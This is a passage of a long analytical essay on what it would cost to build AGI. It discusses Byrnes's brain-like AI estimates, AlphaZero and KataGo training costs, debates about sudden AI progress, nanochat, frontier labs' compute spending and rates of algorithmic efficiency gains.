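These prices also cover only one successful run. Researchers looking for the right design would have to train many wrong ones, though they could abandon most of them early. A thousand full-length attempts would cost $13 million at Byrnes's figure and $670 million at the central one.

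### What evolution already paid for

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error in animals that had to find food and avoid predators. Cotra estimated that repeating evolution's search on computers would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure and more than anyone could buy.

Byrnes doesn't think anybody will need to repeat evolution's search. He points out that people designed every major learning algorithm so far by running small experiments and puzzling over the results, not by blind search. He is right about the history, and evolution was certainly wasteful. But if people design the algorithm, the relevant cost is that of human research into an unsolved problem, which we can't work out from the genome or the length of a childhood.

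The way the brain evolved may also suggest how many discoveries remain. One reader argued that natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain is probably an accumulation of many innovations. An AI with half of them might be a mediocre or very expensive AGI, and finding the rest could take years. Another reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly says that a brain-like AI with important parts missing would not yet do anything impressive. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years therefore survives the objection, but only because it starts counting after the hard work is done.

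### Childhood and school

A person who masters a new robot in a few hours has already spent decades moving their hands, judging distances and learning what happens when things fall over. One commenter similarly argued that a human brain is of little use for science without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults who correct mistakes and choose what to teach next. So even a perfect copy of the brain's learning method might do nothing remarkable without suitable experience and teaching.

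Byrnes replied that bright, energetic people don't need anyone to push them through school. With a library or the internet, he said, they will teach themselves programming or engineering, and email an expert when they get stuck. The commenter answered that such people still grew up among adults and books, and that he knew of no brilliant feral children. Byrnes then revised his essay. He had originally written that simulations based on a correct theory of the cortex would do everything the cortex does, and he changed this to say that researchers could turn such a theory into simulations that do.

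He still thinks the upbringing would be easy to provide. He guesses the young AI would need only some existing simulated environments where it can move around and stack blocks, and free access to the internet, especially YouTube. This would cost far less than raising a child, but nobody knows whether it would be enough, and Carmack's doubts about simulations apply here too.

Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks instead of decades because computers can run faster than brains, gather experience in parallel and skip much of what children spend their time on. He assumes a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce twenty years to about ten weeks, so reaching two weeks would require a speed-up of more than 500-fold.

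A commenter noted that an AI learning from the outside world has to wait for results, and a wheat trial takes a season however quickly the AI thinks. Byrnes answers that an advanced AI could run hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once. That might save time, but the laboratories would cost money.

Machines have one large advantage over people in learning skills. Each new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning, but once an AI had learned it, its owner could copy that AI. Even a long and expensive education would cost little per worker if the expense were spread over a million copies.

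### Culture as a hidden input

Farming and science also depended on knowledge that earlier people had accumulated, so it is misleading to credit them to the brain alone. People with essentially modern brains have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for about 96% of that time nobody farmed.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1861 and then died at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo, as the Yandruwandha did, but they left out preparation steps that make it safe and grew weaker however much they ate. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that no individual could easily have worked out in a few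 weeks.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large this inheritance is. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10²⁴ FLOP each, their combined thinking comes to roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, although most of it went to daily life rather than invention. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a few very capable AIs might take a long time to get far beyond what people already know, just as a handful of modern humans who suddenly appeared among chimpanzees could not quickly build a modern society.

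Byrnes's main counterexample is language. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had not grown up with any sign language, created one with its own grammar when schools brought them together. This shows that children contribute a lot to language themselves, but they needed a community to create one, and younger children who joined later made it more systematic.

His stronger answer is that an AGI would not have to rediscover what humans have already learned, because it could read. He imagines an AI that has never encountered cryptocurrency. It spends a day reading about the subject and trying out the code, which at its speed amounts to months or years of study, and ends up knowing more than any human expert. For a subject like this, where nearly everything is on the internet, acquiring human knowledge would take the AI almost no effort. Henrich's example is harder for this answer to handle, because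 the knowledge was in the habits of a particular group of people, and anyone who wanted it had to live with them. A lot of knowledge about running a factory or a hospital ward is probably like this too.

### Learning a trade or developing an AI for it

Another commenter asked whether Byrnes's view really differed from that of researchers who expect AI systems to do the development work. The commenter argued that in both cases an automatic process produces an AI that can do the job. People also have to work out how to learn a skill, or go to school for it, so the commenter asked why it should matter whether we call the process learning or development.

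Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. He said language-model researchers would probably propose training the AI on emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever had to do that. Such a project is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the records don't exist. He accepted that the distinction would matter little for the speed of AI progress if development were always as quick and cheap as human learning.

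The commenter thought people would also benefit from building training material for themselves more often. It makes even more sense for an AI, because the owner pays for the material once and every copy can use it.

Byrnes has identified a real difference in cost. A system that learns on the job can start work without specially collected records, which would help most in trades too small to repay a development project. But novices make expensive mistakes. A new restaurateur over-orders fish, hires the wrong cook and gets a bad review. The owner of an AI novice would pay for the same mistakes, and would still need food-safety inspections and a way to deal with angry customers. We require licences, supervision and insurance for people too, even though they can learn new trades without any modification to their brains.

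### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. He argued that long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would build a cruder version that needed perhaps a thousand times as much compute. Companies with big data centres would run it first, combine it with language models and use it to automate large parts of AI research. Progress might be fast, but it would not start suddenly with someone working at home. He also noted that a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet it took many years of research to get from the basic idea to the current systems.

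Byrnes doubts that the combination would work. Training a language model on a phrase used in some context makes it more likely to use the phrase in the same way, whereas a person who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" and tries to understand it. He thinks that adding this kind of imitation to a brain-like system would get in the way of its trying to understand. He also expects researchers to do most of the long search for efficiency while the system is still an obscure toy.

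No brain-like AI exists to test this on. But Greenblatt's sequence is the usual one for new technology, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where so much money can be made. If Greenblatt is right, the first AGI of this kind would be expensive, and only later ones would be cheap.

### Language models in 2026

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicted that language models would help find the new kind of AI only in the way that Google and programming software do, and would not do independent research as people do. Language models have improved quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in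 September 2026, but not on software engineering.

Language models have also produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. AI companies say their models now do part of the research on new models. Search engines do neither, so Byrnes's comparison looks badly out of date. His narrower prediction, that language models will not discover a brain-like replacement for themselves largely on their own, has not failed so far.

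He also wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if they did, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery. But it would matter a great deal for the cost of AGI. Machines would then do the expensive search that he leaves out of his 30 person-years, and automated research would lead directly to a system that learns each trade by itself.

Byrnes responded to the newer results in 2026, in the comments on his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He still thinks people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He thinks the models learned the whole structure of mathematics from human writing, and that later training only adjusts it a little. Mathematicians who read a language model's proof can fit it into concepts they already have, which he compares to learning a stranger's name. A teenager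 who sets out to master advanced number theory, he says, needs years to acquire the concepts.

That may describe the unit distance result fairly, but most mathematics that humans publish also fits into concepts that other mathematicians already have. Byrnes said he was stating an opinion without defending it, and that he found it hard to turn the supposed limitation into concrete predictions. He was confident that language models could not take science centuries beyond our imagination and colonise the galaxy, but nothing that happens in the next few years could test this. He had been more definite in 2025, when a reader asked about his example of the billion-dollar company, and he said that even in 25 years language models would not be able to found one and build it up without human help.

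## AlphaZero: one program for three board games

Byrnes used AlphaZero as his example of a program that builds its understanding from scratch. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in December 2017. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and beat a leading program in each. DeepMind reused the code almost unchanged from game to game but had to train a new network for each one.

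### How the program learns

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search looks ahead. It follows an imaginary line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, runs the network there, and adds the resulting v to the average for every move along that line. During training it did this 800 times before each move. It has to divide its effort between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open Go program built on AlphaZero's method. At each position the search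 picks the move with the highest score:

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations from this position, and n is how many of them began with this move. After 100 simulations, a move that has a probability of 50% and that the search has already tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.11. An untried move with a probability of 5% gets 0.55, so the search may well try it next.

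AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends, favouring the moves that its search visited most. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and π is the share of simulations that each move received. If the network rated a player's position at 0.2 and that player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. If the network gave a 10% probability to a move that received 60% of the simulations, the second term pushes that probability up. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

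### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The first program in the series, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had learned from human experts' moves and from self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and used one network instead of AlphaGo's two.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so each position supplied eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't use it. AlphaZero also allowed for draws and used nearly the same settings for all three games. Although more general, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

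AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with predictions. Their program, MuZero, turns the board into a set of numbers and learns how those numbers should change after each move. The numbers don't have to correspond to anything on the board, as long as they lead to good predictions of the best moves and the result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

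However, MuZero still needed a game to practise on. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames of play, which would take more than ten years at the usual 60 frames a second. MuZero finished in 12 hours, whereas Carmack's joystick robot had to play in real time. The learned model was also a weaker substitute for the rules in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to a hundred times longer than in training, but in Atari its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its predictions were less accurate in Atari.

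### Hardware, training time and strength

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. It used 5,000 of them to generate the games and another 16 newer ones to adjust the parameters. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours and the shogi program Elmo after 2. In the final matches, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest, and it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. It examined 60,000 positions a second in chess, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

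A nine-hour run can still be expensive, because 5,000 chips do as much work in that time as one chip does in five years. The table roughly estimates the cost at $3 per chip-hour, about what cloud companies charged in 2019 for a V100, a common data-centre GPU. Silver and colleagues say that one of their 5,000 TPUs ran a network about as fast as a comparable GPU, so the same price should be roughly right for both.

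| Training run | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs, 9 hours | 45,000 | $135,000 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,000 TPUs, 12 hours | 60,000 | $180,000 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs, 13 days | 1,560,000 | $4.7 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 GPU-years | 648,000 | $1.9 million |
| KataGo, 2019 | 27 GPUs, 19 days | 12,300 | $37,000 |

Wu estimates that AlphaZero's Go run used only 41 TPU-years, which would take about three days on the same chips and cost $1.1 million. These figures exclude salaries, failed experiments and the earlier AlphaGo programs.

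### KataGo's savings

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, traced part of the saving to individual techniques by removing one at a time and measuring how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

AlphaZero's network learns to judge who is winning from the results of games, and each game yields only one result, so it needs many games. But it learns to choose moves from long searches, which make each game slow. KataGo dealt with this conflict by running a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, which made training 1.37 times as fast. Three other general techniques sped up training by factors of 1.25, 1.30 and 1.60.

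Two more improvements relied on knowledge of Go. KataGo learned to predict who would own each point on the board at the end, as well as who would win. A network that misjudged one corner could then learn which corner it was, which the result of the game alone doesn't show. Predicting ownership gave a factor of 1.65. Telling the network about features such as ladders, a common way of capturing stones, contributed to a further factor of 1.55.

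Multiplied together, the gains from the general techniques made training about 3.6 times as fast and those from the Go-specific ones about 2.6 times, or 9.1 times in all. Wu thinks his short tests understated the gains, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to better engineering. No single technique accounted for most of the improvement. So a general program could learn Go without an expert's help, but that help cut the compute needed by more than half.

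Spending didn't stay low for long, because KataGo's developers went on to train stronger networks. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the latest ones had taken over 15,000 GPU-days, about $1.1 million at the same price. In the same paper, an opponent trained to exploit these networks' blind spots beat KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent.

### What each new game required

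For a new game, the programmers had to supply the rules and a way to represent the board and moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what this involved. The network received a Go position as 17 grids of numbers, a chess position as 119 and a shogi position as 362, including grids for details such as castling rights and captured pieces. The programmers also scaled random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and cut off chess and shogi games that went on too long. This is very little work compared with the decades experts had spent refining chess programs.

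The trained model didn't carry over from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero learned its second game no faster for having learned the first, whereas a person who knows chess starts shogi with some idea of what a fork is. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), acknowledged that AI systems often failed when their task changed even slightly.

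AlphaZero could learn each game from nothing because the rules are a perfect simulator. A short piece of code can compute exactly what position follows from any move and who has won at the end. DeepMind could therefore generate 44 million chess games without hiring players or collecting game records, limited only by compute. A plumber's apprentice has no such simulator, because nobody can write down exactly how an old pipe will behave when someone turns the valve, and each attempt on a real pipe takes time and may cause a flood.

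AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, had a simulator too, since DeepMind could run as many copies of the game as it liked. But StarCraft II is harder to learn from scratch. Players command armies in real time, see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions before they find out who has won. A program that starts with random moves almost never finds a sensible plan, so DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate nearly a million recorded human games.

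Ordinary self-play was also a problem because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that practises only against its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore built a league of past and present versions, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. It also trained a separate network for each of the game's three factions. AlphaStar used no tree search. After 44 days of training, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it was not clearly better than the best of them. Moving from board games to StarCraft had required human data again and a new training scheme, even though the task was still a game with a score.

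### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the earlier debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger as a result. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies to stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. DeepMind had instead simplified its program and gone from beating no professionals to beating them all in about two years, without any self-improving AI. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But he thought that if even general AI needed specialised parts to progress, a narrow program should not have been able to do so much without them.

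Hanson replied that computer science already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think that the latest one was the last anyone would need. He wanted to know whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy, and success at Go was little evidence of that. He said better evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

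AlphaGo Zero shows that a simple program can replace a large body of human knowledge when it can easily generate its own experience. Yudkowsky extended this to areas where experience is hard to get, but the results in Go can't justify that step. Hanson's reply was sound about Go, but the test he proposed has since gone against him, because the broadest systems of 2026 are language models with fairly simple designs. KataGo fits his view that progress comes from many small improvements. It also shows how quickly a leading laboratory's advantage can shrink, since it was trained on fewer than 30 GPUs and overtook a program that had needed 2,000.

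### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden progress

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance more like an ordinary industry. Yudkowsky thought a few people with the right idea could produce a sudden leap, and compared this to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane wasn't much use until engineers had greatly improved it, and that by then aviation had become an industry with steadier progress.

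Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large a leap AlphaGo had been. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year; a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four. DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, or 16 years of progress at the old rate. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind had been five years ahead of the trend. After reworking the numbers and allowing for its extra hardware, he settled on about ten. Yudkowsky suspected that people could make almost any breakthrough look smooth if they chose the measure afterwards.

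Go favours Yudkowsky, because a ten-year jump is hard to call steady progress. But Christiano attributed the jump to how very few people had been working on Go before DeepMind brought in far more engineers and computers. Chess had received much more attention, and its programs were already far better than any human when AlphaZero arrived. Christiano expected fewer such jumps in fields where companies were already spending billions.

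Christiano also conceded that if AI systems could improve AI in the way AlphaZero improved at Go, progress would be extremely fast. Whether they could depends on how cheaply they could test their ideas. A Go program can play and score a practice game within minutes at almost no cost, but a researcher with a new training method has to train a model to see whether the method works.

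## Large language models: short code, expensive training

The program that trains a language model is short enough for one person to read in a few days, and training a small model now takes less than two hours and costs less than $50. But the companies that make the most capable models spend billions of dollars a year on compute. Most of their research compute seems to go to trying out ideas, and much less to the training runs that produce the finished models.

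### What the code contains

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released nanochat in October 2025. It is a complete small chatbot, including everything from the code that processes raw text to the web page where a user types a question. Willison (2025) gives its length as about 8,000 lines of code, nearly all in Python. A later guide, programmerraja's *Nanochat*, counts about 15,000. Both figures are near the bottom of the range Carmack suggested for AGI.

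In the *nanochat* file list, one file defines the transformer, which takes about 500 lines according to Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*. Others download text and feed it to the chips, save progress, test the model and produce its replies. Another part of the program splits text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model reads and writes. Training first produces a base model from a large general collection of text, then adjusts it to hold a conversation. For the arithmetic, nanochat relies on PyTorch, a far larger software library of the kind Carmack allowed for.

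Karpathy suggested renting a machine with eight H100 chips for about $24 an hour. Four hours of training, for roughly $100, produced a model that could hold an almost coherent conversation. Contributors have since competed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as quickly as possible. GPT-2 took 168 hours and about $43,000 to train. The leaderboard in *nanochat* shows the program reaching GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in 3.04 hours in late January 2026, and in 2.76 hours a week later. The gains that week came from small changes, such as less precise arithmetic and larger batches of text. The record in programmerraja's guide is 1.65 hours, for about $48.

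A model at this level writes fluent sentences and gets some easy questions right. It also invents facts and loses track of longer conversations, so nobody could rely on it for office work. Users can improve it by changing one number, which makes the network deeper and adjusts the other settings to match. *nanochat* describes a larger version with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens in 33 hours for about $800. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so this run used 6 × 1.9 billion × 38 billion, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI used nearly 50,000 times as much for GPT-4. No single machine could do that in a reasonable time, and nanochat's 15,000 lines don't include the software for spreading one run over thousands of machines.

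### What a frontier model costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million and that the hardware for it cost $800 million to buy. The first figure is much smaller because it includes only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assume that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, or about 8% over a three-month run. The owner can use the hardware for something else afterwards, but someone has to pay the $800 million before training can start.

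Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figure includes pay in company shares, and falls to 19–33% without it. So paying people to think of improvements and write the code was a large expense, though usually smaller than the hardware.

Compute has since become more dominant. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

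### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. To find out how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would have cost about $346 million.

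MiniMax and Z.ai later listed on the stock market, which made it possible to repeat the calculation for them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the three companies.

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
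| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, the generation of artificial training data, basic research, and models the companies never released. These shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The OpenAI documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company had spread its research costs over several years. The table also measures spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look at results. Even so, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for final runs to be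 the main expense.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's total was about ten times the final-run compute, partly because a company's total includes research that never leads to a product. The cost of one final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the research needed to make that run work.

The two costs can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute in the final training of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* points out that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

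### Data centres and capital spending

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. In the first half of the year it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Of the $8.95 billion, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. Spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It was $433 million in all of 2023.

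OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The data centres it rents used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the later figure to about 1.7 million H100s, some 200,000 times as many as nanochat needs. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that price, 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $72 billion up front.

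The hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, are doing most of this building. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. A month later, Epoch AI described the worldwide total as approaching $1 trillion a year. In June it calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Only part of this spending pays for developing models, because the same data centres also serve customers and run older kinds of software.

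Orders for later years are larger still, but Anthropic redacted its exact total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two press estimates. Reuters estimated at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by including spending that may not happen.

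### The price of using a model

These totals have risen, but any given level of ability has become cheaper. Customers usually pay by the token, so the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. The cost of a task and the price per token can therefore change at very different rates. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs one cent. If a later model costs $2 per million tokens but writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, its answer costs about four cents, although each token is 80% cheaper. The later answer may be much better, or the customer may have paid for reasoning that an easy question didn't need.

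*Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates the price decline using open models, which any company can download and run, to reduce the effect of changes in competition. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds that the efficiency of running a model of a given quality improved about threefold a year. Byrnes, who discusses the paper in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the main cause is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one.

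Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 made typical work about 25% cheaper than Fable 5. These figures aren't comparable with the yearly threefold gain because they compare successive models from one company, reflect both lower prices and more efficient models, and don't hold quality fixed.

Prices also differ from costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. With such a large margin, a company's prices can fall without any technical progress or stay the same despite it. Lower prices also don't necessarily reduce anyone's bill. Axios notes that usage has grown faster than compute costs have fallen.

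### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. The best-known estimate of how fast it improves comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They analyzed more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.5 and 64 times.

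Later estimates are higher. Ho and other colleagues estimated sixfold gains a year in 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. In an Epoch AI essay on software progress, a researcher who worked on the threefold estimate now guesses about tenfold, but says his guess might change from day to day. The last column below applies each rate to a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion today, assuming chip prices stay the same.

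| Source | Gain per year | Cost of the same ability in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 times | $111 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | $28 million |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 times | $10 million |
| MIRI, low figure | 16 times | $3.9 million |
| MIRI, high figure | 60 times | $278,000 |

In the first row, copying a frontier model after two years still requires the budget of a well-funded company, but in the last row a small business could afford it.

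The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues' first study covered initial training on text, while MIRI's also includes improvements from later stages of training. Another difference is that MIRI's post measures catch-up progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match an existing model. If the original developer wasted a lot of compute, a competent follower will appear to have made a huge advance. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had produced most of the effect, because both companies had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that excluding those models would give a result similar to earlier ones.

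Comparing models from different companies can greatly overstate how fast efficiency is improving. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took a fifth of the compute. If that were a trend, efficiency would be improving about 244 million times (5¹²) a year. The difference arose because OpenAI was better at training than xAI. Ho and colleagues' statistical model treats all developers as equally good at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower.

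Distillation saves training compute only when a larger model already exists. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

### Improvements that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find which ideas had produced the gains. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but testing the changes together showed a gain of only 7.9 times. Including published estimates for what they couldn't test still left the total below 100 times,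 far short of the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

The team then repeated the comparison at several sizes. The older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another and was standard before the transformer arrived in 2017. In both designs, error falls with compute according to a formula of this kind:

error = 1.9 + A × C^(−b)

C is the compute used in training, and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid, since nobody can predict every next word. A and b depend on the design. In the team's runs, b was about 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times as much compute removed about 19% of the avoidable error. The LSTM had a lower b, so it fell further behind as the runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to about 1.3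 × 10²² FLOP gave a gap of 352 times for an early kind of transformer. That amount of compute is the team's figure for a notable model in 2023, and is far less than GPT-4 used.

A second improvement also mattered more at large scale. From 2020, developers tended to use extra compute mostly for bigger networks. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues credit this change with a factor of 3.7 at the same budget. Everything else they counted, including several well-known refinements of the transformer, contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, after rounding, and the first two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

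If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from using two discoveries on ever larger computers. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have given only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law. That weakens the suggestion that researchers in 2008 could have got surprisingly far with today's papers and their own chips. The papers would have helped, but the most valuable idea in them would have helped much less on those chips than it does on today's.

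The result also helps explain why experiments are so expensive. An idea that will matter a lot at full size may look unimpressive in a small test. Other ideas do well in small tests and then fail, as Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described. Researchers can only find out which ideas work at full size by paying for larger tests.

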